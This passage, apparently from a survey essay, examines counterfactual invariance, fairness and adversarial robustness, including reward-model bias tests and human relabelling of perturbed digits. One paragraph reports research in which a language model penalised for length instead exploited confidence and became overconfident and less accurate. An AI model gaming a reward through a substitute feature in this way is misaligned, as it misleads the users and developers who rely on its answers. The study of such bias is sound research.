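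### What invariance implies for ordinary data

Each reviewer wrote only one version of the review, so the counterfactual texts usually don't exist. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive conditions that an invariant predictor must satisfy on ordinary records, provided the records include Z. The symbol ⊥ denotes statistical independence, so f(X) ⊥ Z means that the predictions have the same distribution for every value of Z.

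| Direction | Further assumptions | What an invariant f must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Y causes X | none; confounding and selection may both occur | f(X) ⊥ Z among cases with the same Y |
| X causes Y | no selection; confounding may occur | f(X) ⊥ Z |
| X causes Y | no confounding; selection may occur; the association is purely spurious | f(X) ⊥ Z among cases with the same Y |

An association is *purely spurious* if the unaffected part and Z together contain all the text's information about Y. The theorem gives no condition for cases in the causal direction where confounding and selection both occur.

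The film review example explains the first row. The star rating is the only link between the genre and the unaffected part of the text, so among four-star reviews, the genre carries no information about that part or any prediction that depends only on it. Across all reviews, the genre may well carry such information. If romances really get better ratings, an accurate and invariant model will predict better ratings for them.

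The reverse holds for the product reviews with confounding. The type of product affects the sentiment and the votes but not the unaffected part of the text, so sentiment and prediction are independent overall. Comparing only reviews with the same number of votes would create an association between them, because a poorly written review with many votes is probably about a book, and book reviews tend to be positive.

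Training can penalise a model for violating whichever condition applies. Veitch and colleagues compare the model's predictions for Z = 0 with those for Z = 1, either overall or separately for each value of Y. They add λ times the difference to the usual training loss, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. They tried both penalties on BERT, an early language model.

One experiment used clothing reviews from Amazon, with a good or bad score as Y. The researchers set Z by a coin toss for each review and, depending on the result, added "xxxxx" or "yyyyy" to the end of words such as "the". They then resampled the reviews so that Y and Z matched in only 30% of cases, which made the suffixes useful for predicting Y. Because the suffixes carry no meaning, swapping them produces an exact counterfactual text. The task is anticausal, so the suitable penalty is the one computed within each value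 of Y. With that penalty, only 1.4% of predictions changed after a swap, and there was little effect on accuracy. With the overall penalty, the best result was 2.8%, and a strong penalty greatly reduced accuracy.

The other experiments used the star rating as a proxy for real sentiment. The causal task was to predict helpfulness, from 58,393 training reviews, and the anticausal task was to predict whether the product was in the "Clothing" category, from 157,616. To make approximate counterfactuals, the researchers swapped positive adjectives for negative ones and vice versa. The matching penalty made the model less sensitive to the swaps on both tasks, but the overall penalty made it more sensitive on the category task. The matching penalty also helped when the association between sentiment and label changed. Sentiment and label agreed in 30% of the training data, and when they agreed in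 80% of the test data, the unpenalised helpfulness model did worse than chance. Models with the matching penalty did much better on the changed data, though they were somewhat less accurate on data like the training data.

The conditions depend on the causal graph being right. Veitch and colleagues assume that Z is independent of the unaffected part, at least among cases with the same Y, but they acknowledge that a common cause can make this false. It is probably false in the loan example, since people who keep several pets tend to have more money. The correct repayment rule is invariant because it ignores pets, but it would approve pet owners more often than other people, which violates f(X) ⊥ Z. A bank that enforced this condition would have to turn away some pet owners who would repay, or lend to other people who wouldn't.

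### Identical statistics, opposite models

Even with the right graph, a model can satisfy the condition and still be as far from invariant as possible. Suppose each input records Z, which is 0 or 1, and W, the result of a fair coin toss that is independent of Z and Y. One model outputs W, and another outputs Z XOR W, which is 1 if Z and W differ and 0 otherwise.

| Z | W | First model: W | Second model: Z XOR W |
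|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both models output 1 half the time, whether Z is 0 or 1. Their predictions are independent of Z, overall and for each value of Y, so they satisfy every condition in Veitch and colleagues' theorem. But changing Z never alters the first model's prediction and always alters the second's. No statistic computed only from the predictions, Z and Y can distinguish the models.

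Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, use the same construction to prove a more general result: no set of independence conditions puts an upper or lower limit on how often changing Z would change a prediction. Veitch and colleagues had already said that their conditions were necessary but not sufficient for invariance, and hoped that enforcing them would help anyway. It did in their experiments, presumably because ordinary training doesn't produce models like the second one. But an auditor who finds that predictions are independent of Z has not shown invariance. She needs pairs of inputs for that, and if she had access to the second model, a single pair would show that it is not invariant.

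### Counterfactual fairness

The definition has an older relative. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, consider a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had she belonged to a different demographic group. For a protected attribute A, other features X and a prediction Ŷ, they require

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a'}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

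for every y and every possible value a' of A. The subscript A←a' means the same as do(A = a'), and U stands for the background terms. The calculation follows the steps that gave the loan applicant counterfactual savings of 2.15. Kusner and colleagues use probabilities because the known features may not determine the background terms exactly. Fawkes and Evans show that for a predictor that is a fixed function of its inputs, the two definitions are equivalent.

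Changing a person's attribute A can also change other features that depend on it, as an example about car insurance shows. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else. Let A be 1 for that group and 0 for everyone else, let U be aggressiveness, and suppose that a taste for red cars is X = A + U and the accident rate is Y = U. An insurer that prices by X alone never sees anyone's race, but it would charge a driver with A = 0 and U = 2 more if she had belonged to the other group, because her X would have been 3 instead of 2. An insurer that prices by X − A would charge her for U = 2 either way. An auditor who changed only her recorded race and left the car the same would wrongly clear the first insurer and wrongly condemn the second.

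A model is guaranteed to be invariant to A if it uses only features that A doesn't affect, as Kusner and colleagues prove. A model that uses a feature A does affect can also be invariant. In an example adapted from Fawkes and Evans, a feature equals a coin toss, 0 or 1, plus 2 if A = 1. A affects the feature but not whether it is even, so a model that uses only its evenness is invariant. Fawkes and Evans prove that for discrete variables such cases are infinitely rare among possible causal models. If A affects every available feature, as many people believe race and sex do, then the only invariant model is almost always one that gives everybody the same answer.

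The two definitions have the same form but different purposes, and a violation of counterfactual fairness need not be an error. Kusner and colleagues describe a world in which prejudiced employers refuse to hire members of one group, who then default on loans more often. Because group membership (A) affects default in this world, a model that predicted every default correctly would violate counterfactual fairness. Kusner and colleagues accept this because they don't want lenders to pass on the effects of the prejudice. For misclassification, however, the irrelevance assumption fails here, because the correct prediction changes with A and the model's prediction should change too.

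The same problem can arise with attributes that seem harmless. Veitch and colleagues treat sentiment as something that should not affect a review's predicted helpfulness, but they note that an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed and therefore more helpful review. If she had been less enthusiastic, her review would have been shorter and probably less helpful. A model that predicted the shorter review to be less helpful would violate invariance and be correct. They say the analyst must judge for each application whether to count such a dependence as spurious.

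### Edits that change something else

Testing for invariance directly requires pairs of inputs. For texts, somebody has to write them, which people do well but slowly. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, found that an ordinary classifier lost 10% to 37% of its accuracy on counterfactual texts written by people. They also generated such texts automatically by replacing important words with their antonyms and reversing the label. These texts test whether a prediction changes when it should, which complements a test of invariance.

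Language models can now rewrite texts in bulk, but they tend to change more than they should. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in *reward models*, which score a language model's answers so that training can favour the better ones. A reward model is invariant to an attribute if the score stays the same when only that attribute changes. Reber and colleagues chose an attribute that clearly shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel, and added typing errors only to the reviews that did.

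One of these reviews began "It wsa great" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o was asked to make it start with a consonant and change nothing else, but it also corrected the typing errors. The new version began "Great to see" and scored −5.6. An evaluator who attributed the higher score to the initial consonant would report a violation that doesn't exist. A side effect could also hide a real violation by moving the score in the opposite direction.

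Their remedy is to rewrite the text a second time, restoring the original attribute. If R is the reward and Re(y, w) is a rewrite of y with the attribute set to w, they estimate the effect for a text that originally had the attribute as

R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

The second rewrite, which began "It was great", also scored −5.6, so the estimated effect is zero. GPT-4o wrote both texts in the comparison, and neither has typing errors. Across all the reviews, this estimate stayed near zero as the researchers added more errors, while the estimate from single rewrites moved further from zero.

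The method assumes that the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score adds to the attribute's effect without interacting with it. A rewriter that made positive reviews more detailed and negative ones terser would break the first assumption. A second rewrite also can't fix an edit that changes too little. In one of Reber and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o turned a negative review into a positive one by replacing "worst" with "best", but left in the remark that the reviewer had given the film a 2 instead of a 1.

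Reber and colleagues estimate an attribute's average effect, which is not enough to show invariance. If adding an attribute raises half the scores by one point and lowers the other half by one point, the average effect is zero even though every score has changed. The average is still useful for assessing claims of bias, such as the common claim that reward models favour long answers. The apparent effect of length was much smaller with double rewrites than in a plain comparison of long and short answers, and Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the supposed bias comes from the plain comparison.

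### Invariance tests of reward models

Some recent work still uses the plain comparison. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF (2026)* plots average reward against length for answers to mathematical problems and finds that several standard reward models score shorter answers higher. But these are different answers to different problems, so length could be a proxy for difficulty. The paper's other test is closer to a counterfactual one. It adds the same flattering prefix to both answers in a pair and checks whether the reward model still scores the better answer higher.

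An easier way to get clean pairs is to keep the answer fixed and change the prompt. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) made pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they describe somebody as black or white, or as female or male. They generated 16 answers to each prompt, kept only those that contained no words describing race or sex, and had a reward model score each answer under both versions of the prompt. Only the person asking or described therefore changed between the two scores. Scores averaged 0.243 higher under the white prompt than under the black one, and the white prompt got the higher score in 69.0% of comparisons. Scores averaged 0.236 higher under the male prompt than under the female one, and the male prompt got the higher score in 73.8%. These differences violate invariance because the test used only pairs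 for which race or sex should make no difference.

Part of this difference is harmless in training because the method compares answers to the same prompt, so a bonus that every answer gets under the white prompt cancels out. But answers also scored slightly better under the prompt that had produced them, by about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for sex. This rewards a language model for tailoring its answers to the group. When Demir and colleagues trained a small language model with this reward, its answers became more helpful but also differed more between groups. Four modified versions of the training reduced the effect without eliminating it.

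Making a model less dependent on one named attribute can make something else worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with a penalty for long answers. Its answers became shorter, but it also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions, which did not happen without the penalty. They explain that features such as length and confidence tend to occur together, so a model that can no longer gain from one will exploit the other. A test that varied only length would have missed the overconfidence and the loss of accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published attempts to remove such biases and found none that reported enough evidence to show that the bias had been removed rather than replaced by another.

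Even after naming an attribute, researchers must decide where it is irrelevant. For each of the 2,582 pairs of prompts in their full dataset, Demir and colleagues had to decide whether race or sex should affect the answer. A language model sorted the pairs using a policy written with domain experts. It labeled 1,737 pairs as requiring the same answer, such as requests for cooking instructions, and 379 as requiring different answers, such as requests for notable female or male filmmakers. For the remaining 466, including requests for advice before a blind date, either was acceptable. Demir and colleagues call the labels contestable, and a change of answer that counts as an error under one policy could be correct under another.

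## Does the correct label really stay the same?

Demir and colleagues needed a written policy to decide which pairs of prompts should get the same answer. Researchers usually skip this step for small changes to an image and assume truth proximity, meaning that c(x') = c(x) for every x' in the perturbation set. If this assumption is false, a changed prediction may be correct.

The correct label changes at the boundary between two classes. For example, when the prediction of Freiesleben's perfect classifier changes from 3 to 9, the correct label changes too.

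A second argument shows that no choice of radius can avoid this. Suppose the inputs are the numbers from 0 to 1, and the correct label is constant within 0.1 of every input. Then 0 has the same label as 0.1, which has the same label as 0.2, and so on up to 1. Every other number lies within 0.1 of one of these, so all inputs have the same label. A smaller radius only means more steps. The argument works in any connected space, meaning one that doesn't fall into separate pieces, because any two points in it can be joined by steps that are each no longer than the radius.

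Adapting the radius to each input, as Chowdhury and Urner do, helps everywhere except at the boundary. If the correct answer is "no" below 0.5 and "yes" from 0.5 upwards, the answer stays the same within a tiny ball around 0.499, but every ball around 0.5 includes inputs whose correct answer is "no".

The chain has to pass through every part of the space, so truth proximity could still hold around the inputs people submit if none of them is near a boundary. Every path of small changes from a 3 to a 9 might also pass through scribbles that are neither, in which case a ball around a clear 3 need not contain a 9. But the ball may contain scribbles, and a prediction change on a scribble doesn't prove an error, because a scribble has no correct label.

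### Counting the false alarms on strings of bits

Diochnos and colleagues use random strings of bits as inputs, so we can count the inputs close to a boundary. Let the correct rule c and the model f both be "x₁ and x₂", which gives "yes" only if the first two bits are 1. The other bits don't affect the label, and the four possible values of the first two are equally likely.

| First two bits | Correct answer and prediction | Flips needed to change the prediction |
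|---|---|---|
| 11 | yes | 1 |
| 10 | no | 1 |
| 01 | no | 1 |
| 00 | no | 2 |

One flipped bit can change the prediction for 75% of inputs, although the model is never wrong. For a rule that lists k bits, Diochnos and colleagues prove that the share of inputs whose prediction can change within r flips is

2⁻ᵏ × [C(k, 0) + C(k, 1) + … + C(k, r)]

for r of at least 1, where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i bits out of k. With k = 2 and r = 1, this gives (1 + 2)/4. By the error-region comparison, which requires f(x') ≠ c(x'), the share is zero for any number of flips.

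They also compared the definitions on rules that a program called FIND-S had learned from examples. The strings had 100 bits, and the correct rule listed between 1 and 100 of them. FIND-S starts with a rule that lists all 100 bits. Whenever the correct answer for a training string is "yes", it deletes every bit that is 0 in that string. If the correct rule lists 20 bits, only about one string in a million is a "yes", so the 7,232 training strings almost never include one. Without one, FIND-S deletes nothing, and the learned rule answers "no" for practically every string, which is practically always correct.

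On average, it takes about 50 bit flips to change this rule's prediction but only about ten to make it wrong. Measuring robustness by prediction change therefore overstates it about fivefold, for the same reason as in the toy problem with eighteen superfluous bits. When the correct rule lists eight bits or fewer, FIND-S learns it exactly, and the same measure understates robustness. With eight bits, about four flips change the prediction on average, but no number of flips makes it wrong.

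With a second program, which swaps bits in and out of a list of at most eight, the definitions nearly agreed once the correct rule had 20 bits or more. How badly prediction change misleads therefore depends on how the learned rule differs from the correct one, and an evaluator without labels doesn't know how they differ.

### When the label changes and the prediction does not

FIND-S goes wrong when the correct answer changes and the prediction stays the same. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, call such an input an *invariance-based adversarial example*:

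f(x') = f(x), but c(x') ≠ c(x)

Jacobsen and colleagues built an image classifier that can also run backwards. It turns an image's pixel values into an equally long list of numbers. One number per class is that class's score, and the rest have no influence on the prediction. They took the scores from one image and all the other numbers from a second, and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second image but had exactly the scores of the first. This worked on handwritten digits and on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The network's error rate on unmodified ImageNet photographs was 29.5%, similar to standard networks such as VGG19 (28.7%). They found much the same weakness in a conventional network by using a search instead of running the network backwards.

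These changes are as large as swapping one picture for another, so they don't refute truth proximity for small changes. But they show how much comparing predictions can miss. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that the same misclassified image can result from two different changes. If the starting image has the same correct label as the misclassified image, the prediction changes and a label-free test can detect the error. If the starting image has a different correct label but the same prediction, the test detects nothing.

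Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for invariance-based examples within the small balls that researchers use to test robustness. They used MNIST, a standard collection of 28×28-pixel images of handwritten digits. For each of 100 images, a program looked for the most similar image of a different digit, allowing for slight rotations, shifts and changes of size, and then moved the original towards it. One version of the program tried to change as few pixels as possible, while the other could change every pixel by up to ε on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand.

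Forty people then labelled the altered digits, mixed with an equal number of unaltered ones. Tramèr and colleagues counted a label as changed if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new one.

| Permitted change | New label, altered by program | New label, altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – |
| Few pixels (26 on average when successful) | 55% | – |
| Every pixel by up to 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
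| Every pixel by up to 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Work on handwritten digits, including Robey's, commonly uses a radius of 0.3. For at least a fifth of these digits, a ball of that size contains an image that people read as a different digit. The true share could be much higher, since at a radius of 0.4 a person with an image editor succeeded in making such an image more than twice as often as the program did.

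The next table compares three models on two tasks. The first is the usual robustness test, in which an attacker tries to change the prediction and the model must still predict the digit's original label. The second uses only images whose label people had changed, and the model must predict the new label.

| | No defence | Binary-ABS | Trained against changes up to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the original label, ε = 0.3 | 0% | 77% | 92% |
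| Agrees with people's new label, ε = 0.3 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Keeps the original label, ε = 0.4 | 0% | 60% | 7% |
| Agrees with people's new label, ε = 0.4 | 51% | 8% | 16% |

The middle column shows a published defence that builds a statistical model of each digit. Both defended models do much better than the undefended one on the usual test at ε = 0.3, but they never agree with people when the digit has really changed. The second and fourth rows are based on few images, but a further experiment supports the same conclusion. Tramèr and colleagues trained models against changes of increasing size, and the larger the change, the less often the model agreed with people's new labels. Even models trained against changes below 0.1 agreed less often than an undefended one.

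Their most striking case is a model whose designers had proved that, for at least 87% of test digits, it gives the digit's correct label to every image in a ball of radius 0.4 around it. On the 100 images that the program had altered by up to 0.4, the model still gave the original label 96% of the time, but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the 50 images altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is valid. But if a model provably outputs "3" throughout a ball, and the ball contains an image that people read as a 5, then the certificate proves that the model is wrong about that image.

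### Why no radius is right

Tramèr and colleagues trace the problem to the measure of distance. They call a distance *aligned* with the labels if every input that shares x's label is closer to x than every input that doesn't. Pixel distances are not aligned. In one photograph of a goldfinch, they replaced the bird with a pineapple. Random noise that changed the photograph by the same distance was invisible, so an image with a different label was as close to the original as one with the same label.

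If the distance isn't aligned at x, some input x₁ has the same label as x but lies at least ε*(x) away. A model that keeps its prediction constant only within ε*(x) may therefore still get x₁ wrong. Enlarging this radius at all would cause another error, because a model that is right about x would then be wrong about the nearest input with a different label.

They also prove that finding an aligned distance is as hard as finding a perfect classifier. Anyone who had an aligned distance could classify every input correctly by keeping one labelled example of each class and giving each new input the label of the closest example. Conversely, anyone who had a perfect classifier could define an aligned distance as 0 between inputs of the same class and 1 otherwise. This supports the suspicion from the loan example, where only someone who knew that pets were irrelevant could choose the right scale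 for them. But alignment is a stricter requirement than truth proximity, because a useful ball has to exclude inputs with other labels but needn't include every input with the same label.

Ordinary test data may not reveal that a ball is too large. In a simplified version of another example from Tramèr and colleagues, the feature x₁ is +0.5 or −0.5 in the data, and its sign is the correct label. A second feature, x₂, is +1 or −1 and has the same sign as x₁ in 99% of the data, perhaps because whoever collected the data removed unusual cases. A model that looks only at x₂ is 99% accurate, and changing each feature by up to 0.99 can't alter its predictions. But lowering both features of the input (0.5, 1) by 0.6 gives (−0.1, 0.4), which changes the correct label to negative while the prediction stays positive. Tramèr and colleagues think that digits have features like x₂. The number of bright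 pixels, for example, has little to do with whether a shape is an 8, but it predicts 8s fairly well in MNIST.

Their evidence comes mostly from digits, the only images on which models could then withstand sizeable changes. For photographs, they cite other people's results. A change of 16/255 per pixel can make a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, and changes of 25/255 can reliably mislead people about small colour images. Both are well above the 8/255 that Robey allows for such images, so this evidence doesn't show that truth proximity fails at the usual radius for photographs.

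*On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (Rauter, Nocker and colleagues, 2023) tested whether training could prevent errors on both ordinary and invariance-based adversarial examples. Ten people relabelled 500 digits that Tramèr and colleagues' program had altered. A network trained on these digits and on ordinary adversarial examples correctly classified 79% of ordinary adversarial examples and 71% of invariance-based ones. A network trained only against the ordinary kind scored 88.9% and 57.9%. Adding the relabelled digits therefore improved accuracy on invariance-based examples but reduced it on ordinary ones, so the trade-off remained.

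The choice of labels greatly affected the results of retraining. When Rauter and colleagues retrained an undefended network on only the 500 altered digits, its accuracy on normal digits fell from 99.9% to 95.0% with people's labels and to 7.9% with the program's labels. They describe the program's labels as those of the images it started from, which are the labels that would be correct under truth proximity. Such a large drop from 500 images is surprising, and the experiment would be worth repeating with other networks.

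### Small changes that sway people

In all these experiments people's judgement serves as the correct label. If an adversarial perturbation also influenced people, that label might be less stable than it seems. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 38 participants. The researchers added a layer that imitates the blurring in the human eye to each of ten image classifiers, then altered photographs to mislead all ten at once. Each pixel could change by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is visible. Participants saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns, and had to choose between two answers, such as "cat" and "dog".

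Of the 35 people who sorted cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on the altered pictures than on the originals. Any visible noise might reduce accuracy, so the researchers also turned the perturbation upside down before adding it, which keeps the same amount of noise but no longer misleads the classifiers. Twenty-two of the 35 were less accurate with the perturbation the right way up than upside down. In another test, neither of the available answers was correct. For example, the picture might show an aeroplane that the researchers had altered so that classifiers would label it a dog. Participants chose the answer that the alteration was meant to produce more often than chance.

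*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with the same design and numbers of participants, so it probably uses the same data. It reports an increase in errors of 4 to 9 percentage points over the upside-down version.

Elsayed and colleagues ask whether their altered pictures fooled people or changed the true class. They answer that the class stayed the same, because people with unlimited time generally still gave the original label. This standard is sensible, but it requires two kinds of human judgement, a hurried one that can be mistaken and a careful one that decides what is correct. If the correct label were whatever people say about the altered picture, no alteration could fool them. Elsayed and colleagues accept that an attempt to fool people with unlimited time would need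 a better source of truth than people's labels.

Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and used much smaller changes, between 2 and 16 on the same scale. In three experiments, each with nearly 400 participants, people saw two altered versions of one picture and chose which looked more like a given class. In one experiment, they might be asked which of two versions of an omelette picture looked more like a cat. One version had been altered to push classifiers towards "cat" and the other to push them towards a different class. In other rounds, the question was about that other class.

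People tended to choose the same version as the classifiers. The 95% confidence interval for the average bias was 3 to 5 percentage points above chance in one experiment and 5 to 7 in the other two. With changes of only 2 out of 255, people in the omelette-style experiment chose the version favored by the perturbation 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network that was not used to make the pictures did so 85.3% of the time.

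This bias is real, but it doesn't change the correct label. People can pick the more cat-like of two omelette pictures without thinking it shows a cat. When Veerabadran and colleagues showed people single pictures and asked what was in them, they made few errors even with the largest of these changes. With the older perturbations of up to 32, a small effect remained without a time limit: people confused cats and dogs in 13.5% of cases, against 8.9% for the control pictures. Veerabadran and colleagues say this may be partly because the perturbation covered up important details.

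Two other studies concern whether people can predict how a machine will label an image. In one experiment in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018), 87% of participants identified the machine's wrong answer more often than chance, even though the attack had altered only 2% of the pixels, near the image's border. But people can recognise what misled a machine without being misled themselves. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes how general this ability is, and attributes much of the agreement between people and machines to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. With better controls, agreement fell almost to chance.

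For a typical photograph, then, these studies support truth proximity at small radii. The assumption is less safe for a picture that already looks a little like something else. Elsayed and colleagues show a cat that resembled a dog before they altered it, and they judged that a change of 8 out of 255 made it look more like a dog even on long inspection. When people already disagree about the label, a very small bias can change the majority answer, as the boundary arguments would lead one to expect.

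### Separated classes and class-specific changes

A defender of label-free tests can reply that most inputs are nowhere near a boundary between classes. Freiesleben writes that training data from different classes lie far apart, though he gives no measurements. If he is right, a small ball around a real photograph will rarely include images from another class.

For MNIST, however, separation in the data did not protect the labels. A model can fit its training images and keep its predictions constant within a radius ε of each one only if no two differently labelled images are within ε of each other. The certified model's success at 0.4 suggests that digits largely meet this condition. But people can also label images that would never appear in the dataset, and the altered digits lie in the gap between the classes. Tramèr and colleagues remark that even an infinitely large MNIST might not contain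 them, because its digits are so carefully centred and cleaned. Truth proximity depends on the distance to the nearest image that people *would* label differently, which can be much less than the distance to the nearest differently labelled image in the data.

Separation also depends on how inputs are distributed. Diochnos and colleagues use a theorem about how fast a set of bit strings grows when we add every string within a few bit flips of it. They apply it to the strings a model gets wrong, but it also holds for the strings in a class. For strings of 10,000 random bits, if a class contains 1% of all strings, about 117 flips are enough to get from half of all strings to one in the class. Photographs are far from random strings, so their classes may be much better separated, but we would need to check this.

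Another reply is to choose the radius or the transformation class by class. A half-turn leaves an 8 as an 8 but makes a 6 into a 9, and some digits may keep their label under larger pixel changes than others. The tester can base this choice on the model's own prediction, without knowing the label of x. Suppose the model calls a digit an 8, the tester turns it by 180 degrees, and the model now calls it a 3. At least one of these predictions is wrong. If the digit was an 8, it is still an 8 after the turn, so the second prediction is wrong. If it wasn't an 8, the first prediction is wrong.

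The same reasoning works for any set of changes that is safe for every member of the predicted class. It is easy to believe that a half-turn is safe for every 8, but harder to believe this of a radius, because the radius has to be small enough for the most ambiguous 8 that anyone might submit, which may lie very close to a 3. If a tester picks a radius that is safe for only most 8s, some of the reported errors will be false alarms.

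### How relabelling could settle it

People can measure the rate of false alarms by relabelling a random sample of the pairs that the test reports as errors. A random sample from the whole ball would be less useful. It would mostly contain the original image with faint noise, so almost none of the labels would change, and we would learn little about the rare images that an attacker looks for. If people relabelled 300 randomly chosen reported images and every label stayed the same, we could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the reported images had changed their label. Cho and colleagues did a check of this kind on language models and found that 38% of the reported errors they inspected were false alarms.

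The labellers shouldn't know the original label, and they should have plenty of time, given what Elsayed and colleagues found. They also need a way to say that an image has no clear answer, so that an image they no longer agree on isn't counted as keeping its label.

A certificate needs a harder test because it covers every input in the ball, and a random sample cannot show that the correct label is constant throughout. Someone has to search for exceptions, preferably both by hand and with a program. Finding none is evidence for truth proximity, but not proof.

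Relabelling works for digits and photographs because careful human judgement is a reasonable standard there. It wouldn't work for the loan applicant, because her form doesn't show whether she would repay. The bank could lend to a random sample of applicants and see who repays, but it would observe each applicant either with the extra pet or without it, never both. It would still need causal knowledge to tell whether the pet changes the outcome.

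## Can a feature that is not a cause justify a change?

The causal definition counts a prediction change as an error if none of the altered features affects the outcome. But many good predictions rely on such features. Doctors infer diseases from symptoms, although the symptoms don't cause the diseases. Under the causal definition, a doctor who changed a diagnosis because the patient developed a fever would be making an error. Predicting a cause from its effects in this way is called anticausal prediction, and Veitch and colleagues' film-review task was also anticausal.

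### A fever and a drug that lowers it

Suppose that 10% of a clinic's patients have a certain disease. Of those who have it, 80% have a fever, and so do 10% of those who don't. By Bayes' rule,

P(disease | fever) = (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.08 / 0.17 ≈ 0.47

P(disease | no fever) = (0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.02 / 0.83 ≈ 0.02

A model whose only input is temperature should therefore assign a 47% chance of disease to a patient with a fever and a 2% chance to a patient without one. The fever justifies the higher figure even though it doesn't cause the disease.

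"Justifies" here means that each figure is the best estimate given the evidence. If we pick one patient with a fever and one without, there is still a 53% chance that they share a label, meaning that both have the disease or neither does. We can't assume that they do, though, so the argument that at least one of two differing predictions must be wrong doesn't apply to them.

It does apply if the feverish patient takes a drug that lowers her temperature. The drug doesn't change whether she has the disease, but the model's estimate drops from 47% to 2%. If the clinic tests only patients whose estimate is above 30%, she goes home untested despite a 47% chance of being ill.

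Her temperature could also have fallen because she recovered, and then the lower estimate would be right. The model receives the same two temperatures in both cases, so we have to know how the difference arose, as with the applicant who either lied about her income or mended her roof. The drug intervenes only on her temperature, which has no causal effect on the disease, whereas recovery changes the disease and her temperature falls as a result. Comparing two patients involves no intervention. Under the causal definition, the drug's effect on the prediction is therefore an error, but the model can still use temperature.

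### When it pays to ignore a symptom

It may still be unwise to use a feature that people can change so easily. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* discusses a credit score that depends on a person's debts and address. Paying off a debt probably makes someone more likely to repay a loan, while moving to a richer neighbourhood probably doesn't. The paper suggests that a scoring system would be more robust to such behaviour if it used only causal features.

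In the clinic, following this advice would mean ignoring temperature and giving every patient a 10% chance. We can compare the two models by their worst performance across a set of circumstances, as the paper does for prediction in general:

R(g) = max over P in 𝒫 of E_P[loss(g(X), Y)]

Here g is the model, and 𝒫 contains every population that the permitted interventions can produce. The loss can be the squared difference between the estimate and the truth, where the truth is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise. The table gives the average loss if none, half or all of the feverish patients take the drug before the clinic measures their temperature.

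| | Nobody takes the drug | Half take it | All take it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that uses temperature | 0.062 | 0.079 | 0.096 |
| Model that gives everyone 10% | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.090 |

The model that uses temperature has a better worst case than the model that ignores it, unless more than about 83% of feverish patients might take the drug. A model that also used information about who had taken the drug would do better still, which is one reason doctors ask patients whether they have taken it.

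The best available model can still make errors that fit the causal definition. Even if only one patient in a hundred takes the drug, the fall in that patient's estimate is unjustified, but the clinic would be foolish to stop measuring temperatures because of it.

### The digit someone meant and the digit someone reads

Handwritten digits raise a harder objection. If the correct label is the digit the writer intended, every pixel is causally irrelevant to the label, because her intention caused the pixels and changing the finished image can't change what she intended. If somebody neatly redraws her 3 as an 8 and the model changes its prediction to 8, the causal definition counts this as an error, although anybody would read the new image as an 8. Requiring the change to be small doesn't solve the problem, because Tramèr and colleagues found that people often see a different digit after changes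 within the usual radius.

The objection assumes that the label was produced in a particular way. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* describes three ways a collection of digits could get its labels.

| How the labels arise | Causal relation | Can editing the finished image change the label? |
|---|---|---|
| A writer receives a label and draws it | the label causes the image | no |
| A writer chooses a digit, draws it and records the label | her choice causes both | no |
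| Somebody looks at the image and labels it | the image causes the label | yes |

All three causal models could produce the same images with the same labels, so we can't tell from the data alone which one is right. Whoever defines an error has to specify what the label means.

The digit the writer intended is sometimes the right standard. If a forger changes a cheque from $300 to $800, the bank should still pay $300, because that is what the customer meant. A program that reads the amount as $800 has read the image correctly, but the bank pays the wrong sum. In other cases, the writer's intention is useless as a standard. Freiesleben imagines a postal service that pays the sender €5 whenever its digit-reading program sends a letter to the wrong address. An attacker collects the money by writing digits that the program will misread. It would be odd to judge the program by her intention, since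 she wants it to make mistakes. A better standard is how a postal worker would read the digits.

With that standard, redrawing a 3 as an 8 changes the correct label, as it should. But the irrelevance condition can no longer show that faint noise leaves the label unchanged, because any pixel might affect how a person reads the image, so none counts as causally irrelevant. In the graph, every pixel is therefore irrelevant under one meaning of the label and possibly relevant under the other, so the graph doesn't distinguish a redrawn digit from one with invisible noise under either meaning. To distinguish them, we need to know how people's readings respond to particular changes, which the relabelling experiments measured.

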